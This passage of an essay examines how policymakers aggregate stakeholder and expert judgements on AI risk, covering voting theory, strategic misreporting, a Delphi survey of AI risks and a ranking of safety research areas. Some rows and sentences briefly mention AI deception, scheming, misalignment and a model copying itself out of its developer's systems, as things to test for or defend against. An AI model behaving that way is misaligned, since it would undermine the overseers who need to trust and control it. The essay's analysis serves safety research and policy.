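Such cycles are common in real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines a test of older language models on 57 subjects that records the accuracy, speed and length of their answers. On formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers. Two of the three measures ranked GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, two ranked Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and two ranked GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. A search through sets of three measures found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

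Arrow's theorem is less of a threat to one stakeholder weighing several criteria than it is to groups. The philosopher Susan Hurley pointed out that the ranking of options on a criterion can't change the way a person's preferences can, so there is little reason to demand a procedure that works for every possible ranking. A stakeholder who sets swing weights also does much more than count how many criteria favour an option. One person can compare swings on different criteria because all the values involved are their own. When the voters are groups, no one person holds all the values being compared.

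### Why averaging is still possible

Arrow's theorem allows the regulator to average the groups' weightings, because it covers only procedures that use rankings alone, and an average also depends on the weights. Suppose the security officials change their weights from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Their scores become 80 for testing, 40 for redress and 30 for competition measures, so they rank the interventions exactly as before. Any procedure that used only rankings would therefore give the same result as before. But the average changes from a three-way tie at 50 to 53 for testing and 48 for each of the others.

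Arrow excluded this kind of information on purpose. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility (how much they value an outcome) to another's, because nobody can say how strongly one person must prefer something to make up for someone else's opposite preference. He softened this view late in life, accepting in a 2012 interview that letting voters grade options as good or bad, instead of only ranking them, "changes the nature of voting".

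Stakeholders can avoid Arrow's impossibility result by grading options instead of ranking them. Ordering options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, once these are restated for grades, but the grades have to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if people may have very different standards for calling something good, their grades carry no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result applies.

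Amartya Sen, an Indian economist, found in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not avoid the impossibility unless those strengths can be compared between people. The press release for Sen's 1998 Nobel Prize highlights this work, which showed that whether a consistent, non-dictatorial rule is possible depends on what one assumes about comparability.

The regulator's example shows why. If strengths can't be compared, the unit of each group's scores is arbitrary, and the regulator could just as well measure the consumer advocates' scores out of 200. The advocates would then give testing 70, redress 140 and competition measures 90, which describes their views exactly as well as 35, 70 and 45 did. But the totals across the three groups would be 185, 220 and 195, and redress would win. To use an average, the regulator has to claim that a point for one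 group counts as much as a point for another.

### Who sets the exchange rate

A regulator that averages the three groups' weightings implicitly assumes that the difference between the best and worst possible interventions matters equally to each group. Each group's weights add up to 1, so an imaginary intervention that was best on every criterion would score 100 for all three groups, and one that was worst on every criterion would score 0. Labour representatives whose members may lose their livelihoods could well object that the difference matters more to them.

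A 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi provides a respectable argument for adding scores up. It concerns a society that must choose between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) restates the result. Suppose that society and every individual in it rank lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose too that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

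In rough outline, if society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then its utility for an option can depend only on theirs. When a coin toss decides between two options, each member's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the options, and the same holds for society. The rule that takes members' utilities to society's must therefore preserve halfway points, which makes it a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant.

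Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. As stated, it even allows a group's weight to be zero or negative, and guaranteeing every group a positive weight requires further conditions. The theorem can therefore support a regulator's decision to add up its groups' scores, but it can't justify giving a losing group a third of the total weight rather than half.

Some analysts try to avoid choosing an exchange rate between people by using a formula, such as one that rescales each person's scores so that the gap between their best and worst options is the same for everyone. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rescaling brings back the problem behind rank reversal, because a change in one outcome's costs can break a tie between two others. The formula still sets an exchange rate between people, but that rate depends on which other options are available.

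Another approach is to ask people to set the rate. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, suggest that different stakeholders may deserve different weights at different stages of AI development. They want the public to decide these weights, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts, so that technical arguments can't override public input. The council would face the same problem of reconciling its own members' views. It still seems an improvement, because a council can settle how much each group counts before anyone knows which intervention that will favour.

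Comparability also permits rules other than adding up scores. A regulator that followed the philosopher John Rawls would choose the intervention whose worst-off group scores highest. Here that produces another tie, because each intervention's lowest score is 35.

### When the options lie on a line

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to stop requiring the procedure to work for every possible set of rankings. Suppose the regulator has already chosen testing and only has to decide how long it should last. The consumer advocates want one month, the labour representatives four and the security officials twelve. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each group likes a period less the further it is from its favourite in either direction.

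In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting always produces a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. Here the median voter's favourite is four months. The officials and labour representatives prefer it to anything shorter, and the consumer advocates and labour representatives prefer it to anything longer. The officials don't get the period they wanted, but the regulator can show them that no other period would beat four months in a vote.

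The choice between testing, redress and competition measures has no such structure. When preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle of three options last, but each of these interventions is some group's last choice, so none can be the middle option. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, makes the same point about Condorcet's original cycle.

Christian List and colleagues reported evidence in 2013 that deliberation can bring people's preferences closer to being single-peaked. This seems most likely when discussion shows that everyone is arguing about one thing, such as how strict to be. AI harms differ in kind, so a regulator shouldn't rely on this. For criteria, single-peaked rankings are fairly common but far from universal. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and the rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 1,426 of them.

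### Exaggerated weights

An average reflects how strongly each group feels, so every group has a reason to exaggerate. The consumer advocates' true weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Suppose they report 0, 1 and 0, as if they cared only about harm to individuals. The averaged weights become 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and redress, the advocates' favourite, wins with 60, against 55 for testing and 35 for competition measures. If they had reported their true weights, the three options would have tied.

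Other groups can also misreport their weights. If the officials report 1, 0 and 0 while the labour representatives stay honest, testing wins with 65 and the labour representatives' favourite comes last with 40. If the labour representatives also put all their weight on one criterion, every option ties at 50 again, and the regulator no longer knows anyone's real weights.

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if a voting rule always picks a single winner, at least three options can win, and no voter is a dictator, then in some situation a voter will do better by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard's version also covers procedures that ask for numbers, such as weights. Long before these proofs, critics complained that voters could cheat under the Borda count by putting their favourite's main rival last, and Borda is said to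 have answered that he had meant the method for honest people.

Some rules are harder to exploit than others. In the testing example, the average of one, four and twelve months is 5.7 months, and the officials could raise it to 9.7 by asking for 24 months instead of 12. The median stays at four months whatever they ask for above that. With single-peaked preferences, choosing the median gives nobody a reason to lie. (This doesn't contradict Gibbard and Satterthwaite, whose theorem assumes that voters may have any preferences at all.)

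Medians offer less protection when there are several criteria. Suppose the regulator takes the median of the three groups' weights on each criterion. If all three groups report honestly, every median is 0.4 and the interventions tie. If the consumer advocates instead report 0, 1 and 0, the median for concentration of power drops to 0.1 and testing, their last choice, wins. If they report 0, 0.5 and 0.5, competition measures, their second choice, win. No false report could make redress, their first choice, the outright winner.

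Making groups explain their weights probably does more good than changing the formula. If the advocates give catastrophic misuse a weight of zero, they would not give up even the smallest improvement for individuals to prevent any number of AI-assisted attacks. Few organizations would want to defend that in public, which is one more reason to publish the trade-offs that each group's weights imply.

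### Agreement for opposed reasons

The groups in these examples accept the same forecasts and disagree only about values. When stakeholders disagree about forecasts as well, even unanimous support for an intervention can be misleading.

Suppose the regulator is considering a liability rule for AI incidents. The rule is ambiguous, and the courts will interpret it in favour of either the developers of AI models or the businesses that use them. The table shows each side's gain or loss compared with having no rule.

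| | Courts favour developers | Courts favour business users |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | +10 | −12 |
| Business users | −12 | +10 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Each side is 90% sure that the courts will favour it, so each expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = +7.8 from the rule, and both ask for it. But one side will gain 10 and the other will lose 12, so the total is −2 whichever side the courts favour.

Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with a duel. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, calling the duel off at 0 and dying at −5. They both want to fight only because each is at least 85% confident of winning. If they had similar beliefs about who would win, they would call the duel off.

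A regulator that follows the usual advice, taking its forecasts from subject experts and its values from stakeholders, will reject the liability rule even though everyone affected wants it. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that only a dictatorial way of forming the group's beliefs can guarantee that such a procedure never chooses an option when everyone prefers another. Their result applies to procedures that build the group's beliefs only from individual beliefs and its values only from individual values, and that adopt any belief everyone shares.

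Philippe Mongin proved a related result in 1995 without assuming that beliefs and values are combined separately. In his setup, the individuals and an observer who speaks for the group all maximize expected utility, and a unanimity condition requires the observer to adopt every strict preference the individuals share. If the individuals differ enough in their beliefs and values, the observer has to copy either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under a stronger unanimity condition, no such observer can exist.

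Most writers conclude that the unanimity condition must be weakened or dropped. Mongin (2015) argues for this directly in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, using the example of a poor, traditional country where everyone wants a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group welcomes the bridge because it expects the old way of life to end. The other expects a little convenience and no change to the old way of life. An outside funder can't use both groups' reasons, because they contradict each other, and unanimous support is not a reason by itself. The agreement therefore obliges the funder neither to build the bridge nor to refuse.

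Gilboa and colleagues propose a narrower unanimity condition, under which society must follow unanimous indifference only between options whose outcomes everyone assigns the same probabilities. Society's values and probabilities are then weighted sums of individual values and individual probabilities, respectively, so the two can be aggregated separately. Gilboa and colleagues also worry that politicians could use the impossibility results as an excuse to ignore minority views, on the grounds that nobody can combine everyone's views. The narrower condition removes this excuse by making such a combination possible.

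The liability rule also fails a test that, unlike the total of −2, doesn't require comparing the two sides' gains. The test, from Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013), is whether any single forecast would make the option attractive to everybody. Developers gain on average only if the chance of the courts favouring them is above about 55%, and business users gain only if it is below about 45%. No forecast satisfies both conditions, so the rule amounts to a bet between the two sides. If the stakes were +12 and −10 instead, both sides would gain on average under a shared forecast of 50%, and the regulator could rely on their agreement.

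Mongin goes further and gives no weight to agreements based on opposed values, even when nobody disagrees about the facts. In another version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but both would accept the bridge with both effects. Rejecting such agreements seems too strict for a regulator. If security officials back an incident reporting duty because it helps to catch terrorists, and labour representatives back it because it exposes unsafe workplaces, neither group is mistaken and both get what they want. When agreement rests on opposed forecasts, by contrast, at least one side must be badly wrong and may later regret its support.

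Even agreement on the forecast can mislead if people know different things. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. Each then says whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, since the other ball was probably black. If both say odd, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is two, which is even. Averaging their forecasts would give the wrong answer, but they would reach the right one if they told each other what they drew. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem "complementary ignorance". It is a good reason for experts to exchange evidence before anyone pools their forecasts.

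Giving a range instead of a single figure doesn't remove the problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that people who accept the same range of probabilities can still agree for conflicting reasons, because each can rely on a different figure within it. How to combine forecasts also remains open. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) argues for taking ordinary averages of values but geometric averages of probabilities. Under modest conditions, only rules of this kind let a group stay consistent as new evidence arrives.

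In practice, the regulator can ask supporters of an intervention what they expect it to do. If their answers are incompatible, the regulator can show each side the other's forecast and ask again. If the regulator still rejects an intervention that everyone wanted, it can point to the two forecasts that cannot both be right.

### A fourth intervention

None of this breaks the original cycle. Different group weights can make any of the three interventions win, but whichever wins, two of the three groups will still prefer the same alternative to it. The regulator can do better by changing the set of options.

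Suppose its staff design a rule requiring AI companies to report incidents. The reports would help investigators spot misuse, give injured people evidence for their claims, and show other regulators how much the economy depends on a few companies. The subject experts score the rule at 60 on each of the three criteria, so it scores 60 for every group.

| Group | Testing | Redress | Competition measures | Incident reporting |
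|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials | 70 | 45 | 35 | 60 |
| Consumer advocates | 35 | 70 | 45 | 60 |
| Labour representatives | 45 | 35 | 70 | 60 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 |

Incident reporting beats each of the other interventions by two groups to one. It has the highest average score, and its lowest score from any group is higher than the lowest score of any other intervention. Its scores are within the existing scales, so adding it doesn't change how the others compare. A group also can't easily displace it by exaggerating its weights. If any one group puts all its weight on the criterion where its favourite does best, that favourite rises to 60 and only ties with incident reporting.

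No group ranks the incident-reporting duty first, so a regulator that asked only for first choices would overlook it. A regulator that counted weightings would overlook it too, because only 12% of the possible weightings of the three criteria put it first. The share is that small because anyone who cares mostly about one criterion prefers a specialized intervention.

How good the compromise has to be depends on whether the regulator judges it by majority vote or by average score. An intervention that scores more than 45 with every group would beat each of the three rivals by two groups to one. But at 48 it would have the lowest average of the four, since if it replaced any rival, one group would lose 22 points while the other two gained 3 and 13. Above 50, it would also have the highest average.

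The scores also have to be accurate. A vague measure can look like a good compromise because each group imagines the version it would like, as both sides did with the liability rule. The regulator should therefore write down what the duty would require before the experts score it. If the duty does earn 60 on each criterion, each group gives up 10 points compared with its favourite, rather than the 25 or 35 it would give up if another group's favourite won.

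## Expert panels that rank AI risks and research areas

The subject experts who advised the hypothetical regulator always agreed on the scores. Real experts on AI disagree, and many of the harms they have to judge have not happened yet. Two recent surveys turned such judgements into ranked lists, one of AI risks and one of research that might reduce them. The survey designers did not ask anyone for weights, but they had to choose how to compare deaths with money and one rating with another, and those choices have the same effect as weights.

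### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and surveyed them in three rounds in September, October and November 2025. In the second and third rounds, the experts saw how the others had answered, read their anonymous comments and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The 24 risks came from a database that sorts some 1,700 entries from 74 earlier lists. For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. A single scale covered ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Experts estimated these likelihoods both for "business as usual", in which companies and governments take no extra measures against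 AI risks, and for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
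| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing each other and releasing unsafe systems.

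Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks each at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. These estimates do not imply that a catastrophe is nearly certain, because the risks are probably correlated and nobody estimated the chance that at least one would happen.

The order within the top five means little, because only 0.05 points separate first from fifth and all five intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap. An official could defend treating these risks as a group, but could not use the scores to justify funding work on the first ahead of the fifth.

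### What mitigation changed

Mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk when experts assumed pragmatic mitigations. Experts still gave five risks a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralization (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Environmental harm tied for the highest chance of catastrophe, although it was not among the top five risks by mean severity.

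Competitive dynamics had the largest proportional fall of the leading risks, nearly 60%, compared with about 40% for power centralization. A funder might conclude that the AI race is the easier problem. One expert thought so, at least within the industry, and suggested that developers form a jointly owned insurance company to police each other.

Saeri and colleagues are more cautious about what a large fall means. It may mean that a risk is tractable, that work on it has already begun, or just that a higher starting figure leaves more room to fall. Comparing proportions helps with the last problem, but the scenario was also vague. The researchers described it in one sentence because they feared that specifics, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers. One expert may have imagined a treaty while another imagined better audits, so the difference between the scenarios does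 not measure the effect of any particular intervention.

The researchers say they did not ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost. Like the drug rankings, the study therefore ranks harms, not responses to them. The researchers suggest a separate Delphi study of mitigations. The project's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is worded less carefully. It says experts "point to" stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. Those may be good policies, and some experts argued for them in comments, but the panel never scored them against alternatives.

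### The price of a life in a severity scale

The catastrophic level starts at one million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. If those are equally bad, each death counts for $100,000.

US agencies use a much higher figure, the value of a statistical life, when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, and the Department of Transportation put it at $13.2 million for 2023. At that value, a million deaths would be as bad as losing $13.2 trillion. A loss of $100 billion would be as bad as about 7,600 deaths, a toll the Delphi scale counts as only "severe".

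The implied price also changes from level to level:

| Level | Deaths at the lower limit | Financial loss at the lower limit | Implied price of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Severe | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

Nobody seems to have chosen these prices deliberately. The catastrophic level was originally set to start at $10 billion, or $10,000 a death. After six experts tested the survey, the researchers raised this threshold because they had heard it was too low and had seen estimates that some risks already caused more damage than that every year. The change raised the implied price of a death tenfold, for reasons unrelated to the value of a life. It also left a gap in the scale, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Nirex, by contrast,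 stated its price for a life explicitly, so objectors could challenge it.

The financial limit matters because some experts reached it without counting any deaths. One wrote that AI-assisted scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which comes to $100 billion over five years. Another pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year losing a year's work would count as a catastrophe on the scale, even if society were flourishing. A minister who hears that 18 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe will probably think of mass deaths, even though some of the experts had financial losses from fraud in mind.

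This weakens the argument Saeri and colleagues base on the 10% figure. They say such a chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, and they cite US dam safety guidelines. Those guidelines are mainly about deaths, so they don't show that a 10% chance of losing $100 billion to scams is also intolerable.

Other areas of harm have the same problem. The catastrophic level includes "authoritarian lock-in", but the researchers concede that this might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The survey had no area for harm to AI systems, although AI welfare was one of the 24 risks. The researchers told experts to adapt the human rights column, but many struggled to, so the researchers left the AI welfare results out of their main charts. They warn readers not to take the low ratings as a sign that AI welfare is unimportant.

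They suggest a further Delphi study to agree on the scale. It would be simpler to ask about deaths, money and democracy separately, so that stakeholders could decide how much weight to give each.

### Three ways to order the risks

Mean severity treats every step up the scale as equal, but the lower limit for financial loss rises a hundredfold from substantial to severe and a thousandfold from severe to catastrophic. If one risk is certain to cause severe harm and another is equally likely to cause substantial or catastrophic harm, both have a mean severity of 4. At the lower limits, though, the first costs $100 million and the second costs $50 billion on average.

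Ranking risks by their chance of catastrophe has the opposite fault. It ignores any harm below the top severity level, so a risk certain to kill 900,000 people would score zero.

Ranking risks by mean severity gives a different list from ranking them by chance of catastrophe. False information is in the top five by mean severity, and its chance of catastrophe was 12.8%. AI misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or values, is not in the top five, although its chance of catastrophe was higher, at about 17%. The paper's main table uses mean severity, while MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive page, sorts risks by chance of catastrophe by default.

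For a third list, every expert chose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). Competitive dynamics, which tied for the highest mean severity, did not make the top five. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity.

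Saeri and colleagues think that experts may have picked risks that were prominent outside their own fields, or may have cared about things the severity scale doesn't measure. The second explanation fits overreliance well. One expert chose it because people might gradually lose the habit of judging for themselves, and none of the ten areas of harm covers that directly.

The list of concerns also depends on how the researchers divided up the risks. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are closely related, and between 22.1% and 43.7% of the experts must have picked at least one of them. Combined into a single entry, they might have come first. But the researchers acknowledge that weapons and dangerous capabilities also overlap, and combining those two could have returned them to first place.

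Some of the listed risks cause others, which makes double counting likely. One expert raised the rating for competitive dynamics after deciding that many severe scenarios start with companies cutting corners. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because they thought its effects belonged under other risks. Each approach is reasonable, but a ranking that mixes them favours the causes whose ratings include their downstream effects.

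Three risks rank high however the results are ordered: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization. Based on this study, they are the easiest priorities to defend, because their high ranking doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

### Different panels for different risks

Experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, which they chose themselves. The panels ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The ranking therefore compares one group's view of environmental harm with a different group's view of cyberattacks. As Saeri and colleagues note, people may be especially worried about the risks they work on.

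This matters most for environmental harm, which tied for first under pragmatic mitigations but was rated by the smallest panel. The average expert claimed knowledge of about eight risks, so the panels overlap. Since the data are public, an analyst could compare any two risks using only the people who rated both.

The published results don't break down the rankings by profession or region, so a stakeholder can't see whether people in a similar position ranked the risks differently from the rest of the panel. The public data would allow some comparisons, but many groups are too small to compare. Among those who gave details, 69% worked for universities or other research organizations, 12 people worked for governments, and nine worked for leading AI companies. People from North America and Europe made up 79% of the panel, and two panelists were from Africa.

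The experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies most responsible for addressing them. But the researchers recruited people for their expertise, so no one on the panel represented users or the public. A regulator that adopted the ranking would still have to ask these groups what they thought of it.

### Disagreements about facts, values and words

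Saeri and colleagues call the panel's disagreement about who is vulnerable largely factual, because better evidence could in principle settle it, and its disagreement about who is responsible largely normative. For example, more data won't settle whether a company that rents out computing power should be responsible for what its customers' AI systems do.

When rating severity, the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The researchers attribute this to a lack of past cases, particularly for misalignment and power centralization. That is surely part of the reason, but the severity ratings also mix factual judgments with value judgments, as the impact ratings in the first section did.

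Some of the disagreement arose because the experts interpreted the questions differently. One expert rated governance bodies "minimally responsible" for AI fraud, reasoning that judges are not responsible for crimes. Most of the others took responsibility to include making and enforcing rules. This misunderstanding persisted, although Delphi studies are meant to clear up such misunderstandings between rounds.

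An average also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. An average estimate of a 12% chance of catastrophe could mean that every expert said 12%, or that one in eight said 96% and the rest said zero. A group that thinks officials have ignored its concerns should ask for the whole distribution of estimates.

The forecasts came from specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, some of whom volunteered through a public form. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they used much stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, so their figures are not directly comparable with the specialists' forecasts.

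### Ranking research by importance and tractability

The Delphi panel did not ask what could be done about each risk. An earlier survey did, though only for technical research. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 research areas, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the fields they knew and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

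- Importance: solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability (how much progress a given amount of effort or money would bring): another $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. These areas came top, with the number of ratings in brackets:

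| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
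| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If a fourth had given it a 3, it would have dropped to joint fourth. The ranking of the sixth area, detecting hidden abilities in models, is better supported because it had 16 ratings and the closest agreement of any area. The general preference for testing and monitoring over theory is also more reliable than any single ranking, because it appears across many areas.

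The researchers say that their list of the 15 most promising areas includes only those that averaged at least 4 on both questions. Two of the 15 scored below 4 on tractability: safety in interactions between AI agents (3.86) and understanding how language models reason (3.50). In the full results, 15 areas do meet the threshold, including two that the list omits: transparency and communication protocols, and pluralistic value alignment (making AI serve people whose values differ).

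The survey's summary also lists eight areas as very important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. (The corresponding table has nine rows, including one for understanding how language models reason.) Most concern security, such as controlling access to models, protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software, and stopping a model from copying itself out of a company's systems. Only two areas scored higher for importance than access control, at 4.75, but its tractability score of 2.75 left it 44th of the 76 areas in the final ranking.

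O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes over two to five years for work like this. That is better than treating its 44th place as final, because the ranking depends on the budget stated in the question. The same experts might give a different order if asked about a government with $500 million to spend.

### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying importance by tractability makes sense if both are real quantities. Suppose that solving area P would prevent 1,000 deaths, and that $10 million would get researchers 2% of the way there. If partial progress brings a proportional benefit, the money prevents 20 deaths. Solving area Q would prevent 200 deaths, and the same money would get researchers 5% of the way, which prevents 10 deaths, so the money is better spent on area P.

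The survey instead measured agreement with a statement. Experts might strongly agree that P and Q are both important, since each involves more than 100 deaths, and give both a 5. If they gave P a 3 for tractability and Q a 4, multiplying the ratings would put Q ahead, 20 to 15. Once two areas clearly pass the test for importance, the scale can't show that one is five times as important as the other.

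The scale also has no zero, so an expert who strongly disagrees that money would help still gives the area a 1. A very important area that nobody can make progress on therefore scores 5 instead of 0. Renumbering the answers from 0 to 4 would keep the top five in the same order but move access control from 44th to 48th, because it would penalize uneven ratings more heavily.

Averaging before multiplying can even overrule a unanimous view. In this example, two experts each rate two areas:

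| | First expert | Second expert | Product of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area R (importance × tractability) | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Area S (importance × tractability) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 |

Both experts think S is more promising, but R ranks higher. This resembles the liability rule in the previous section, where combining beliefs and values separately led the regulator to reject something that everyone wanted. Here the problem is easy to fix by multiplying each person's two ratings before averaging across people.

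This survey's definition of severe harm also implies a dollar value for a life. It equates 100 deaths with $10 billion, or $100 million a death, which is nearly eight times the Department of Transportation's figure and 1,000 times the value implied by the Delphi study's catastrophic level. A funder that used the Delphi study to choose a risk and this survey to choose research on it would be relying on two very different values for a life, probably without noticing either.

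### The areas without a score

O'Brien and colleagues left 29 of the 105 areas out of the ranking because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. The excluded areas include every area under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability. Of the respondents who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy. The definition of severe harm may also have put off people who study discrimination or privacy, because the harms they study rarely involve 100 deaths.

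Research on preventing AI from concentrating power is one of the areas missing from the research ranking, although the Delphi panel put that risk near the top on every measure. Its absence is not evidence of how promising the research is, but a funder who read only the ranked table would not see it there.

The researchers list the excluded areas in an appendix and call their results directional. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, which the researchers took as a strong sign that there is useful work to fund. The sign seems weaker than that, since they had invited people because of their work in these areas and asked them to rate what they knew.

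Average scores hide disagreement here too. Building AI systems whose safety people can verify mathematically got middling averages, 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability, but its 12 raters disagreed more than those for any other area. Some must have thought it very promising and others close to useless. A funder might reasonably make a small grant to test who is right, which the average alone would not suggest.

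### A list of priorities without a ranking

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) avoids most of these problems because it doesn't rank anything. A committee of eight scientists drafted it from earlier research agendas, and more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in April 2025. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and the EU AI Office, all in a personal capacity. After several rounds of comments, the committee kept the points with broad agreement.

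The document groups technical research under three headings: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It also identifies topics on which rivals could share results without giving up much of an advantage, such as ways of verifying safety and standards for managing risk. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete on aircraft but cooperate on aviation safety.

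A list like this is easier for rivals to support because nobody has to accept that their own field matters less than someone else's. For the same reason, a funder with money for three projects can't use it to decide which ones to drop. Once the funder has chosen, a group that lost out can quote the document in its favour as easily as a group that won.

The document is more useful for checking what a ranking has left out. Its third heading includes research on helping society adapt to AI, which O'Brien and colleagues deliberately excluded from their 105 areas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), published in July, gives that subject more attention and adds a summary of research priorities by policy area.

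## The European Union's list of systemic risks

The Singapore Consensus could include every research field because it did not oblige anyone to act. The European Union had to be more selective because its AI Act makes companies assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most advanced general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, so the Code had to specify which risks every company that signed it must assess. It went through three drafts, and the final text lists four compulsory risks. Large-scale discrimination was compulsory in the first two drafts but not in the third. None of the published lists gives a weight or a score to any risk.

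### The definition in the Act

The Act treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but a systemic risk has to meet further conditions. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the final text of the Code's safety chapter, list three:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
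- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- The impact can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the company that makes a model to the businesses that build on it.

The second condition puts fundamental rights on a par with safety, but the first may exclude much of what rights groups worry about, since software far weaker than the best models can reject job applicants because of their race. The definition also doesn't specify how many violations of a right would be as bad as a death.

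### Who wrote the Code

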